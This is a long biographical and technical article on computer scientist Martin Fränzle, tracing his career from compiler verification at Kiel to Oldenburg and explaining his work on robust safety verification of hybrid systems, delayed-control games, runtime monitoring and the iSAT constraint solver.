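# Martin Fränzle: career and research in hybrid systems verification

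## Career from Kiel to Oldenburg, and the problem he works on

Martin Fränzle is a German computer scientist who has been a professor at the University of Oldenburg, in north-western Germany, since October 2004. He develops mathematical methods for proving that cyber-physical systems are safe. In these systems, networked computers sense and control physical processes. The university's *New Presidential Board complete*, which introduced him as a vice president, gives autonomous vehicles, production facilities and supply networks as examples.

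### Hybrid systems and the question of safety

A hybrid system mixes discrete decisions with continuous change. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature T changes smoothly, while the heater is either on or off. The standard model of such a system, the hybrid automaton, has a finite set of modes, a law of continuous change in each mode, and conditions for jumping between modes. Suppose it is 0 °C outside. With the heater off, T changes at −0.1·T degrees per hour and would drift towards 0 °C. With the heater on, T changes at 5 − 0.1·T degrees per hour and would drift towards 50 °C. The automaton jumps from "on" to "off" when T reaches 21 °C, and back when T falls to 19 °C.

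Safety verification means proving that no run of the system, from any permitted start, reaches a state marked unsafe. Suppose runs start anywhere from 19 to 21 degrees with the heater on, and everything below 18 or above 22 is unsafe. T only rises while the heater is on, and that mode ends at 21; T only falls while the heater is off, and that mode ends at 19. T therefore stays between 19 and 21, which proves the system safe without calculating any individual run.

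If a computer does the switching and reads the thermometer only at the start and then every 22 minutes, the model needs a clock variable and allows a jump only when the clock reaches 22 minutes. Simulated runs from 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5 and 21 degrees all stay below 22 degrees, however long they continue, and settle into a cycle that peaks at about 21.1. But a run that starts at 20.98 degrees is unsafe. The first reading is just under 21, so the heater stays on for another 22 minutes and the room reaches 22.02. Any reading between roughly 20.95 and 21 has the same result.

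A simulation that happened to begin from the right start would have found this, and one bad run is enough to show that a system is unsafe. But simulation can't prove a system safe, however many runs turn out well, because there are infinitely many permitted starts and each run follows only one of them for a finite time.

One would therefore like an algorithm that takes any hybrid automaton and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe" in finite time. No such algorithm exists, so the problem is called undecidable. The standard proof uses a hybrid automaton to simulate a counter machine, which has a finite program and two counters holding whole numbers. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or check whether it holds zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these operations are enough to carry out any computation.

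A hybrid automaton can store a counter's value n in a continuous variable x as 2⁻ⁿ, so adding one to the counter means halving x. To do this, the automaton enters a mode in which x falls at rate 2 while a helper variable y rises from zero at rate 1, and it leaves that mode when x reaches zero. This takes x/2 units of time, so y now holds half the old value of x, and the jump copies y back into x. Swapping the two rates doubles x, which subtracts one from the counter. To test for zero, the automaton checks whether x equals 1. The other counter's variable stays constant during these operations. If the mode for the program's "halt" instruction is the unsafe one, an algorithm that decides safety would also decide whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

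The construction must distinguish 2⁻ⁿ from 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ for every n, which no physical device can do. Fränzle's work on robust verification grew out of this mismatch between the theorem and real machines.

### Kiel: proving a compiler correct

Fränzle came to the problem through compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. He studied informatics, mathematics and logic at Kiel University from 1983. In 1989 Hans Langmaack, whose research group there worked on compilers, called three students into his office: Fränzle, Yassine Lakhnech and Markus Müller-Olm. A few hours later they were the youngest members of a European research project. Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects*.

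The project was ProCoS, short for Provably Correct Systems. Its first phase ran from May 1989 to February 1992 under the Technical University of Denmark, and its second from 1992 to 1995 under Oxford. ProCoS was modelled on a "stack" of proofs from the Texan company Computational Logic, which linked a Pascal-like language through assembly and machine language down to hardware. An automatic theorem prover had checked every step, but nobody had verified the prover. The computer scientists Tony Hoare, of Oxford, and Dines Bjørner, of the Technical University of Denmark, wanted deeper foundations, with people formalising every relevant property and proving it mathematically. Kiel was responsible for the compiler.

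The compiler matters because a proof about a program normally covers its source text, while the processor runs the machine code compiled from it. Bowen and colleagues recall that by the late 1980s several long-standing compiler errors had come to light, each of which could turn a correct program into incorrect machine code.

Hoare had written down the goal in Bjørner's notebook in November 1987. He asked for a machine M and a translation "code" such that, for every program D in the language,

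behav(M) / code(D) ≤ spec(D).

Here spec(D) is the meaning of the program and behav(M) is everything the machine can do. The stroke means "after", so the left-hand side is what the machine does once the compiled code is loaded. The inequality requires this behaviour to stay within what the program's meaning allows. This is difficult to guarantee because it must hold for every program. Testing tries the compiler only on chosen programs, and it falls short for the same reason that simulating the thermostat does.

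A proof of this kind follows the structure of programs. For the assignment x := x + 1, the compiled code loads x into a register, adds one and stores the result. One then shows that the memory afterwards agrees with the definition of the language. For two statements in sequence, one assumes that the code for each is correct and shows that the joined code is too. Loops and communication between parallel processes need their own cases. ProCoS worked with a language based on occam, which the company Inmos had designed for its Transputer microprocessor. Occam has no recursion, so a compiler can lay out the memory before the program starts. A procedure that calls itself prevents this, because each call needs fresh memory. Fränzle's diploma thesis of February 1991 specified and verified a translator for a recursive, occam-like language.

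In *Provably Correct Compiler Development and Implementation* (1992), Buth, Buth and colleagues on the Kiel team distinguished a correct compiler specification from a correct implementation. The specification defines which machine code corresponds to which source program. The implementation is itself a program, usually in a high-level language, so another compiler has to translate it. An error in that older compiler can introduce errors into the new one, however careful the proofs. The group therefore built its compiler in stages and worked out how the correctness of each stage depended on the one before.

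A controller also has to act in time. Occam already let a program wait for a minimum period. *Towards provably correct code generation for a hard real-time programming language* (Fränzle and Müller-Olm, 1994) describes a language in which the programmer can also state timeliness requirements without reference to any particular processor. Its definition of correctness includes timing, so code that computes the right value too late is incorrect. Proving that the code generator's design is correct therefore also guarantees that the generated code meets all its deadlines.

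Bowen and colleagues, most of them former ProCoS members, write that the Kiel results secured the whole code generation process down to machine code for the Transputer. The European Union's project record on CORDIS describes the second phase's prototype compiler only as "rigorously developed and partially proved correct". Both accounts can be true, since the first covers a series of theses and the second a single piece of software. It seems safer to say that ProCoS worked out how to verify a real-time compiler than that it delivered a finished one.

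By the mid-1990s Fränzle was trying to generate controllers without a hand-written program. *Compilation and synthesis for real-time embedded controllers*, an overview that he and Müller-Olm published in 1999, describes two ways to produce a controller. One is to translate a program that carries time limits. The other is to generate the controller from a specification in Duration Calculus, a logic for real-time systems that came out of ProCoS and can state how long a condition has held in total. His doctoral thesis, *Controller Design from Temporal Logic: Undecidability Need Not Matter*, was on the second method. He submitted it in December 1996 and defended it in April 1997, with Langmaack, Wolfgang Thomas and Bengt Jonsson as reviewers. It received the top grade and, in June 1998, Kiel's best-dissertation award.

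### Oldenburg, Denmark and Oldenburg again

Fränzle has worked at Oldenburg twice, with two years in Denmark in between. The University of Oldenburg's *Curriculum Vitae*, his own account up to early 2018, lists his posts by month.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| June 1989 – February 1991 | Student researcher in ProCoS, Kiel |
| March 1991 – August 1997 | Research assistant, Kiel |
| September 1997 – June 2000 | Postdoctoral researcher in computer architecture, Oldenburg |
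| July 2000 – July 2002 | *Hochschulassistent*, roughly an assistant professor, Oldenburg |
| August 2002 – September 2004 | Associate professor, Technical University of Denmark |
| Since October 2004 | Professor, Oldenburg |

Several of these moves took him to universities that were part of ProCoS. The Danish university had coordinated the first phase, and Oldenburg, where Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog led the local team, was a partner in the second. Fränzle returned to the Danish university part-time as Velux Visiting Professor from 2006 to 2008 and spent a sabbatical there in 2023 and 2024. He has also written papers with the Danish computer scientist Michael R. Hansen over many years.

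At Oldenburg he headed the Hybrid Systems research group. He also coordinated the hybrid systems area of AVACS, a large German research centre for automatic verification, from August 2004 to the end of 2015, and was co-speaker of the doctoral group SCARE from 2012 to 2021. From October 2013 to March 2015 he was dean of the faculty of computing science, business administration, economics and law. He has headed the steering committee of FORMATS, the conference on timed systems, and in 2014 he co-chaired the programme committee of HSCC, the main conference on hybrid systems.

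The records describe his time at Oxford in 2016 and 2017 slightly differently. The English version of the University of Oldenburg's *Prof. Dr. Martin Fränzle* lists him as a visiting professor there. The German version uses *Gastaufenthalt*, a guest stay, and the 2018 document lists a research stay of one full winter semester. He clearly made a research visit, and "visiting professor" may just be a loose translation.

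In January 2020 he became the university's vice president for research, transfer and digitalisation, a part-time office with a two-year term. According to the University of Oldenburg's *University Senate votes in favour of Vice President*, no university in Lower Saxony had explicitly named a department for digitalisation before. Fränzle told the senate that digitalisation was a field of research in its own right, with ethical, legal and democratic aspects, as well as a technical tool for teaching and administration. His term ended at the end of 2021. According to the university's *Senate elects new presidential board*, the psychologist Christiane Thiel succeeded him, and her portfolio covered only research and transfer.

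In April 2022, his group changed its name to Foundations and Applications of Systems of Cyber-Physical Systems. A car with its controller is one cyber-physical system, and the repeated "systems" refers to many of them interacting, as cars do in traffic.

### OFFIS and the division that moved

In December 2004 Fränzle also became a member of OFFIS, a computer science research institute affiliated with the university. He joined the board of its transportation division in March 2011 and chaired that board from 2018 to 2021. His research on automated driving, much of it with his Oldenburg colleague Werner Damm, is closely tied to this division.

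He held the post until December 2021, according to his personal page at OFFIS. The University of Oldenburg's page *Prof Dr Martin Fränzle* is out of date, despite a change date of June 2026. It still lists him as the division's speaker and scientific director, though the division no longer exists, and it lists the SCARE post as current five years after it ended.

On 1 January 2022, OFFIS's transportation division became an institute of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Institute of Systems Engineering for Future Mobility. It stayed in Oldenburg and kept all its running projects and research equipment. OFFIS says about 80 staff changed employer, while DLR (2022) says more than 100, and neither explains the difference. OFFIS had just under 350 employees in 2021, according to its *Jahresbericht 2021*, so either figure is a large loss. Axel Hahn left the OFFIS board to direct the new institute,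 which receives a basic grant of eight million euros a year from the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony.

Fränzle stayed at Oldenburg University. He co-wrote *DLR Institute of Systems Engineering for Future Mobility* (Bolles, Hagemann and colleagues, 2022), which presented the institute to systems engineers, but listed the university as his affiliation. He remains a member of OFFIS.

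### CAUSE

His main current collaborative role is in CAUSE, a doctoral programme on technical systems that can explain their own behaviour. The German Research Foundation (DFG) approved it in May 2024 with about eleven million euros over five years. Three universities share the programme, and TU Hamburg (2024) named its own Görschwin Fey as overall speaker, with Rolf Drechsler as speaker for Bremen and Fränzle for Oldenburg. The three had already written a paper together in 2022 on self-explanation in systems of systems, which is listed in *Martin Fränzle*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The first doctoral researchers started in November 2024, and by September 2026 there were 31.

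The programme's premise is that many faults arise where components meet, because whoever designs or operates one component misunderstands the next. Precise specifications help only partly, because in practice they are incomplete. *CAUSE Concepts and Algorithms for*, the project record of the funder, DFG, defines an explanation as timely information that a system gives to a person or another machine. It lets the recipient detect consequences of decisions, or contradictions in its knowledge, that it would otherwise have missed, without knowing every detail of the interaction.

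The shared test case is wind power. A turbine has sensors for wind speed and temperature, controllers that set the angle of the blades, and software that monitors for faults. When something unexpected happens, the operator in the control room should get an instruction that makes sense and is based on the whole system. One doctoral researcher in Bremen works on explainable hardware for turbines, using software prototypes of chips that do not exist yet. Another, in Oldenburg, looks for ways to trace errors that no single part of a program causes.

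Even the developers of an AI system often cannot tell why it produced a given output. Fränzle told Sorge-Röder and Lorenz (2026), in *Developing Explainable Systems Together*, that people have so far mainly asked AI applications to explain themselves, but that "this need exists for every complex system".

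## Verification that allows for noise and delay

### Duration Calculus and the speed of switching

Fränzle's doctoral thesis, *Controller Design from Temporal Logic*, already dealt with the mismatch between undecidability theorems and real machines. Simplified models often let a digital controller switch instantly, so switches can be arbitrarily close together. He suspected that a more accurate model would also be easier to analyse, and tested the idea on Duration Calculus.

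Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus*, describe a logic in which time is a real number and a state is a function that is true or false at each moment. A well-known requirement for a gas burner reads

□(ℓ ≥ 60 → 20·∫Leak ≤ ℓ).

Here ℓ is the length of an interval in seconds, ∫Leak is the total time that unburnt gas escapes during the interval, and □ means "in every interval". Gas may therefore leak for at most a twentieth of any interval lasting a minute or more. A 60-second interval may contain one three-second leak or three one-second leaks.

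If a state can change any number of times within a second, the number of changes can encode the value of a counter. A formula can then describe a run of a counter machine by requiring each second to repeat the pattern of the previous one with one more or one fewer change. An algorithm that decided whether such formulas have a solution would again decide the halting problem.

Fränzle therefore limited how densely state changes can occur, basing the limits on the physics of control circuits. If a state can change at most ten times a second, the number of changes in a second can't represent a number above ten, so this encoding fails. He obtained decision procedures for these narrower classes of models and showed that they include interesting kinds of circuit. The thesis contains a procedure that generates clocked control hardware from Duration Calculus and an algorithm that checks circuits without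 a common clock against a large part of the logic.

Fränzle also changed the definition of a correct controller. Normally, every physical behaviour of the controller must satisfy the formula. In *Synthesizing controllers from duration calculus* (1996), he noted that this condition is undecidable even for fully clocked controllers, and argued that it is stricter than embedded control needs. Relaxing it gave him an automatic synthesis procedure, as far as he knew the first for Duration Calculus with real-valued time, but its computational complexity was a problem. *Compiling graphical real-time specifications into silicon* (1998) treats synthesis as a game that the controller must win, and describes the standard algorithm as too complex for practical use. It explores building the controller from separately synthesised components instead.

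Fränzle then studied the constants in these formulas with Michael R. Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark. Their paper *A Robust Interpretation of Duration Calculus* (2005) defines a formula's truth as robust if small changes to its constants don't affect it. A burner that leaks for exactly three seconds in a minute satisfies the requirement above but fails it if the 20 becomes 20.1, while a burner that leaks for two seconds satisfies both versions. Fränzle and Hansen replaced "true" and "false" with a real number that changes only gradually as the constants change. This makes it possible to approximate continuous time by small discrete steps and use existing procedures for discrete time. dblp lists a further extension of the logic from 2016, *Discounted Duration Calculus*, which they wrote with Heinrich Ody.

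### An ounce of realism

Between his thesis and his work with Hansen, Fränzle applied the same reasoning to hybrid automata. *Analysis of hybrid systems: An ounce of realism can save an infinity of states* (1999) presents a method for proving safety that fails only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise.

*Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata* (Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza, 2013) restates Fränzle's model. Each mode has a formula that relates the variables' values before and after a stay in that mode, and each jump has a formula that relates the values before and after the jump. The formulas may contain addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers over the real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any such formula. One can therefore write "some unsafe state is reachable with at most n jumps" as a single formula and decide it.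 Trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually exposes every unsafe system, but the search never ends if the system is safe.

In the noise model, if the exact automaton can move from x to y during a stay in some mode, its disturbed version at noise level ε can move from x to any point within distance ε of y. Jumps between modes stay exact, but the noise can push in the worst direction every time, and its effects carry over into later steps. Fränzle also assumes that the variables stay within a bounded region.

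These assumptions guarantee that the computation stops. The noisy automaton can reach some set of states in n steps. If one more noise-free step leads to a state y outside this set, the noisy automaton can reach everything within ε of y in n + 1 steps. Any new state found later in the same mode must therefore be more than ε away from y. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart, and there are finitely many modes, so noise-free steps eventually stop leading out of the set. One can calculate in advance a limit on how many steps this takes. The set then contains every state that the noise-free automaton will ever reach. If it contains no unsafe state, the automaton is safe.

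For example, suppose a value starts at 1 and halves at each step, with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. The value lies in [0.4, 0.6] after one step, [0.1, 0.4] after two, and [−0.05, 0.3] after three. Together with the starting point, these intervals form the set {1} ∪ [−0.05, 0.6]. Halving any value in this set without noise gives another value in the set, which proves that the exact system never reaches −1 or below.

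This works even if the noisy system is unsafe. If values of −0.1 or below are unsafe, a fourth noisy step could reach one, at −0.125. But the three-step set is closed under halving and contains nothing below −0.05, which is enough to prove the exact system safe.

If values of 0 or below are now unsafe, halving alone never reaches them, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive. But noise of any size can push the value to 0 or below after enough steps, and noise of 0.001 can do it in nine. A smaller ε only increases the number of steps needed, so the method can't certify the system.

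A full procedure alternates between searching for unsafe noise-free runs of increasing length and repeating the closure test with smaller and smaller ε. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) summarises the result that safety is decidable for robust systems whose states lie in a closed and bounded region. A system counts as robust if it is unsafe, or if it remains safe under some positive amount of noise.

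For the remaining "fragile" systems the procedure may run forever. According to *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012), no algorithm can determine whether a given automaton is robust or fragile, so someone running the procedure can't know whether it will finish. The 1999 paper also shows that safety becomes fully decidable if one ignores low-probability effects of noise, as engineers do when they treat the voltages in a digital circuit as clean zeros and ones.

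Fränzle's description of fragile cases as "pathological, practically uninteresting" is mostly persuasive, because a design that any disturbance can make unsafe is a bad design. Casagrande and colleagues object that robust automata are not a natural model for systems with several stable states. The dynamics must also be polynomial, so one must first approximate the thermostat's exponential temperature curve.

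Casagrande and colleagues implemented a version of the procedure with existing software for real arithmetic. In one of their examples, a value starts at 10 and can shrink by up to half at each move. The exact computation never finishes, because its lower bound keeps getting closer to zero. With noise of 0.5, their implementation stopped after three rounds and returned the interval from −0.19 to 10.5. The true set contains all values greater than 0 and up to 10.

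### Replies to the 1999 paper

In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Henzinger and Raskin cited Fränzle's paper for the broader conjecture that undecidability comes from automata's ability to distinguish points in time with infinite precision. They refuted the conjecture using a different idea of noise.

One approach to robustness compares whole runs. Two runs are close if the same events happen in the same order at nearly the same times, so events at 1, 2 and 3 seconds are at distance 0.3 from events at 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3 seconds. A "tube" is a set of runs that contains, for each run in it, all sufficiently close runs. A mode is robustly reachable only if a tube of runs leads there, which rules out modes that depend on one perfectly timed run. Even this robust form of reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change can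 vary within fixed limits.

Henzinger and Raskin's 2000 proof encodes each computation as a tube of positive width instead of a single run. The tubes have no common minimum width, so a longer computation can use a narrower one. In Fränzle's model, a disturbance of the same size ε affects every stay in a mode, which limits how much information the variables can hold. His theorem also guarantees an answer only for robust systems, whereas Henzinger and Raskin considered all rectangular automata. The two results can therefore both be true, but together they imply that some automata in the 2000 proof are unbounded or fragile in Fränzle's sense, because otherwise his procedure would solve the halting problem.

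In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) added noise to the dynamics. If the exact system moves from x to f(x), the perturbed system can move to any point less than ε from f(x). They counted a state as reachable under perturbation if the perturbed system can reach it for every positive ε. In the halving example, 0 is reachable under perturbation, although the exact system never reaches it. A system is robust if exact and perturbed reachability agree.

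Exact reachability has a semi-decision procedure that confirms every "yes" answer, and Asarin and Bouajjani proved that perturbed reachability has one that confirms every "no". In a robust system the two questions have the same answer, so running both procedures in parallel decides it. Without robustness, perturbed reachability can be undecidable too. Asarin and Bouajjani described Fränzle's theorem as a similar result for one kind of hybrid system and extended the principle to other models, including Turing machines. They attributed the contrast with Henzinger's result to "a small semantical difference". *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) later related a system's degree of robustness to the computing resources needed to verify it.

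In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (February 2026), which cites Fränzle's paper, Abou El Wafa and Platzer use no explicit ε. They keep the exact model and restrict the statements that can be made about it. Claims must use strict inequalities such as x > 0, and assumptions must use weak ones such as x ≥ 0. If x > 0 is true, it stays true when x changes slightly. The restriction excludes the claim −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0.

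They proved that every true reachability claim of this form has a proof in their logic, even if the system repeats loops and runs for an unlimited time. A computer can therefore confirm any true claim of this kind by searching through proofs. Earlier completeness theorems either covered restricted classes of systems or assumed an oracle, an imaginary device that answers undecidable questions. An important predecessor, *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025), establishes completeness and decidability for robust properties of differential equations without jumps.

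This theorem concerns proofs that a system *can* reach a state, and it covers safety claims only for systems without loops and with bounded motion. It therefore does not replace the 1999 theorem. Fränzle's procedure can show that a bounded, robust system stays safe through any number of jumps.

### Controllers that act on old information

A controller's readings can be out of date as well as inaccurate. A controller that sets x′(t) = −x(t) brings x smoothly to zero. If it instead uses the value from two seconds earlier, so that x′(t) = −x(t − 2), x overshoots zero and swings back and forth by growing amounts.

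Delay was a major subject in SCARE, the Oldenburg doctoral group on correctness under adverse conditions. The group's final report, DFG's *System Correctness under Adverse Conditions*, divides these conditions into limited knowledge, unpredictable behaviour and changing structure. It lists among the group's results the first model checker, or automatic verifier, for differential equations with delay. Such equations are difficult because the future depends on the whole curve of past values over the delay period, and no finite list of numbers describes an arbitrary curve exactly. In 2015 Liang Zou, Fränzle, the Beijing computer scientist Naijun Zhan and Peter Nazier Mosaad enclosed each stretch of the curve between polynomials. They computed the coefficients for each stretch from those of the one before, so a constraint solver had only a finite set of numbers to analyse.

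For discrete decisions, Fränzle and his co-authors use games. A controller and its environment move in turn on a finite graph, and the controller must avoid a forbidden position whatever the environment does. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, give an example in which the controller has two actions, a and b, and three positions where it must choose:

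| Position | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leads to 2 | Leads to 3 |
| 2 | Environment chooses 1 or 3 | Loses |
| 3 | Loses | Environment chooses 1 or 2 |

With up-to-date information the controller simply plays a at position 2 and b at position 3. It can also win if its information is one round old:

- If the last known position is 2, the game is now at 1 or 3, so b is safe.
- If the last known position is 3, the game is now at 1 or 2, so a is safe.
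- If the last known position is 1, the controller's own action there determines where the game is now, and repeating that action is safe.

If the information is two rounds old, the controller can no longer guarantee a win. Suppose it starts at position 1 by playing a. The game is then at 2, so it must play a again, and the environment moves to 1 or 3. The controller doesn't know which, so it must play b. The game can now be at 1, 2 or 3, and either action could lose. Starting with b leads to the same problem. The environment has no guaranteed win either, because the controller might guess correctly every time.

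Mingshuai Chen, Fränzle, Yangjia Li, Mosaad and Zhan published an algorithm for safety games with delay in *What's to Come is Still Unsure* (2018), followed by a journal version in 2021. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the direct approach, which turns the delayed game into an ordinary one by adding a queue of the controller's actions that have not yet taken effect. With two possible actions and a queue of ten, each position needs 1,024 copies.

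Chen and colleagues instead solve the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, up to the delay required. A controller that can win under a long delay can also win under a shorter one, so positions lost at one stage stay lost at later stages, and the algorithm can shrink the graph before it continues. Fränzle and colleagues report that a naive implementation was faster than the queue method, even when that method used state-of-the-art solvers. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) notes that the work also handles messages that arrive out of order and a limited number of lost messages. The 2025 paper then extends delayed control to games in real time.

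Chen and colleagues conjectured that each safety game has a "decisive" delay, at most exponential in the size of the game, such that a controller that wins under this delay wins under every delay. Fränzle, Paul Kröger, Sarah Winter and Martin Zimmermann proved this through a connection with delay games, which Hosch and Landweber had studied since 1972. In a delay game, one player must reveal moves in advance. A controller with old information is in much the same position, since it must choose its moves before it knows what its opponent has done. A safety game with a delay of δ moves translates into a delay game in which one player reveals δ/2 moves in advance, and this player wins exactly when the controller does.

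Known results about delay games therefore carry over. Deciding whether a controller can win a safety game, where it must avoid a danger, under every delay is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide this with a moderate amount of memory, but it probably needs a very long time in the worst case. If the controller must reach a goal instead, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

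The correspondence no longer holds when players can choose at random. Delayed communication also deprives the environment of information, and a controller that randomises can exploit this. It can win some games with probability 1 even though its counterpart in the delay game is certain to lose. The 2025 journal version adds that for every rational probability from 0 to 1, there is a game that the controller wins with exactly that probability when it plays optimally.

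### Monitoring with imperfect sensors

The 1999 noise model is based on the worst case, so taking more measurements never helps. In *Bayesian hybrid automata* (2021), Kröger and Fränzle added probabilities. Their automata maintain estimates of imprecisely measured quantities, along with the uncertainty of those estimates, and can base decisions on them.

Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, return to fixed error limits but distinguish between kinds of error. Their subject is runtime monitoring, in which software checks a system against a specification while the system operates. Following an ISO standard, they model a measurement as

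m(t) = τ(t) + Δ + ε(t),

where τ(t) is the true value, Δ is a calibration error that stays the same, and ε(t) is noise that differs from one reading to the next. Suppose a thermometer has a calibration error of up to 0.5 degrees and noise of up to 0.1. If two readings differ by one degree, the calibration error cancels out and the true difference is between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees. A monitor that treated each reading as a separate interval of ±0.6 would allow anything from −0.2 to 2.2.

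To get the sharper answer, the monitor has to calculate with Δ and ε as symbols. But each reading adds a new ε, and a quantity that accumulates over time keeps all of them, so a monitor that runs for months would run out of memory. In the paper's example, a factory robot must not go beyond 4 in either the x or the y direction, and the monitor works out the robot's position from noisy acceleration readings. After 3.1 seconds, x is 0.0354 plus or minus up to 0.0094, and this margin already consists of four separate terms.

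The possible positions form a zonotope, a symmetrical shape made by adding together one line segment for each error term. To limit memory, the monitor replaces this shape with a slightly larger one made of fewer segments. The larger shape still contains every possible position, but the extra area can cause false alarms. The monitor can merge parallel segments without loss, but the robot can turn, so its segments point in different directions and some loss is unavoidable. Finkbeiner and colleagues compared the speed and false alarm rate of several ways to simplify the shape, and built the best one into their monitoring language, RLola. On realistic benchmarks, it was faster and more precise than existing methods.

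## Solvers that search for unsafe behaviour

Fränzle's 1999 result shows that robust systems have a decision procedure, but deciding the formulas involved soon takes too much computation. From 2004 he and his colleagues therefore built solvers that search directly for unsafe runs. Most of this work took place in AVACS, a research centre that joined the universities of Oldenburg and Freiburg, Saarland University and the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken until the end of 2015. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it with about 30 million euros. According to DFG's *TRR 14*, automatic verification could initially handle only isolated aspects of a system, such as timing or continuous control, and the centre wanted to treat them together. Werner Damm was the centre's speaker, and its three areas were hybrid systems, which was Fränzle's area, real-time systems, and the structure of large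 systems. Fränzle's main partner on solvers was Bernd Becker's group in Freiburg.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for an unsafe run of at most k steps by writing all such runs as one formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Unsafe(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Unsafe(sₖ)).

Here s₀ to sₖ are the successive states, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula is true if s₀ is a permitted starting state, all k steps follow the system's rules, and at least one state is unsafe. A solver looks for values that make the formula true.

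The thermostat reads the temperature every 22 minutes. If the heater is on and the room is at T₀ degrees, the next reading is T₁ = 50 − 0.964·(50 − T₀). For k = 1, the solver must find a T₀ from 19 to just under 21 that makes T₁ greater than 22. It works backwards from T₁ > 22 to find the narrow range of such starting temperatures, which the simulated runs missed. A satisfying answer is a complete unsafe run that an engineer can replay.

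An unsatisfiable answer proves that no run becomes unsafe within k steps, but a run might still become unsafe at step k + 1. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2021), in *ICP and IC3*, describe the usual remedy of combining the search with induction. Suppose the thermostat reads the temperature every 20 minutes instead. After a reading just under 21 degrees, the room can warm to at most 21.95 before the next reading. After a reading just over 19 with the heater off, it can cool to no lower than 18.38. The solver can prove with a single formula, without a start condition, that no step leads from a safe temperature to an unsafe one. The controller is therefore safe for any number of steps.

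Induction fails if some safe state leads to an unsafe one, even if the system never enters that safe state. A variant called k-induction assumes several safe states in a row instead of one, but the formulas grow and it can still fail.

### How iSAT searches

A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are true or false, while an SMT solver also handles arithmetic or other theories. Fränzle and his doctoral student Christian Herde first built HySAT, a model checker for linear hybrid systems that coupled a SAT solver with linear programming. The formula repeats the same step relation for each step of a run. If the solver finds that a combination of values is impossible between steps 3 and 4 because of the step relation alone, the same combination is impossible between steps 7 and 8. HySAT copied such facts to other steps instead of deriving them again.

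Its successor, also called HySAT, was a new solver for nonlinear constraints, including those with functions such as sine and the exponential. Its core was the iSAT algorithm, which Fränzle, Herde, Tino Teige, Stefan Ratschan and Tobias Schubert published in 2007 in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*.

The algorithm keeps an interval for every variable. Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 10], y = x², and either y is at least 9 or x is at least 5.

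1. The solver makes a guess that halves or otherwise cuts an interval, here x ≤ 2.
2. It works out the consequences. Since y = x², y is at most 4. That rules out y ≥ 9, so x must be at least 5.
3. This is a conflict, because x can't be both at most 2 and at least 5.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to the guess, withdraws the guess and adds x > 2 to the formula as a learned clause.

The search continues with the smaller range. Since y is at most 10, x is at most 3.17, which rules out x ≥ 5. So y must be at least 9 and x at least 3, and x = 3, y = 9 is a solution. In practice, iSAT would make these deductions before guessing. The guess comes first here to show how a conflict works.

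Step 2 is interval constraint propagation. The solver first breaks long expressions into single operations, so that x + y² < 5 becomes h₁ = y², h₂ = x + h₁ and h₂ < 5. It has a rule for each kind of operation to narrow the intervals. Learning matters more in larger problems. If a conflict after fifty guesses depends on only three of them, the learned clause excludes that combination whatever the other 47 guesses are.

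Many SMT solvers use a SAT solver to choose which constraints should hold and a separate arithmetic solver to check whether those constraints are compatible. In iSAT, a bound such as x ≤ 2 plays the same part in the search as a true/false variable, so the techniques that had made SAT solvers fast also work on arithmetic. The 2007 paper reports that the solver can handle several thousand arithmetic constraints over some thousands of variables, in formulas with very complicated combinations of "and" and "or". The concluding chapter of Herde's published thesis (2011) gives a figure of some tens of thousands of true/false and real-valued variables.

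These sizes are impressive for nonlinear arithmetic, but a problem's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and each extra step of the system adds a new copy of every variable. Propagation can also be slow. *Accurate ICP-based Floating-Point Reasoning* (Scheibler, Neubauer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which several equations together require an integer to differ from itself. Each propagation rule uses only one equation, so no single rule reveals the contradiction, and propagation removes one value at a time from a range of about two billion.

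### Answers that are only small boxes

Arithmetic with sine is undecidable if variables can be arbitrarily large. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds only when x is a whole number, and no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. iSAT needs a bounded range for every variable. The first example in the manual for iSAT3, the current version (University of Freiburg, 2016), is to find whole numbers from 1 to 100 that satisfy a² + b² = c². The solver returns 3, 4 and 5.

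For real numbers, bounded ranges don't guarantee an exact answer. The solver rounds its intervals outwards so that it never loses a solution, which makes an "unsatisfiable" answer reliable. But it has to stop splitting at some point, and a small remaining box may or may not contain a solution. For example, the equation x² − 2x + 1 = −0.000001 has no solution, because the left-hand side is (x − 1)², which is never negative. But if x lies between 0.999 and 1.001, adding the separate intervals for x², −2x and 1 gives a range from about −0.004 to 0.004. A solver that stops there can't exclude the box and reports it as a candidate. A proof of safety is therefore sound, but someone has to check an apparent unsafe run because it may be a false alarm.

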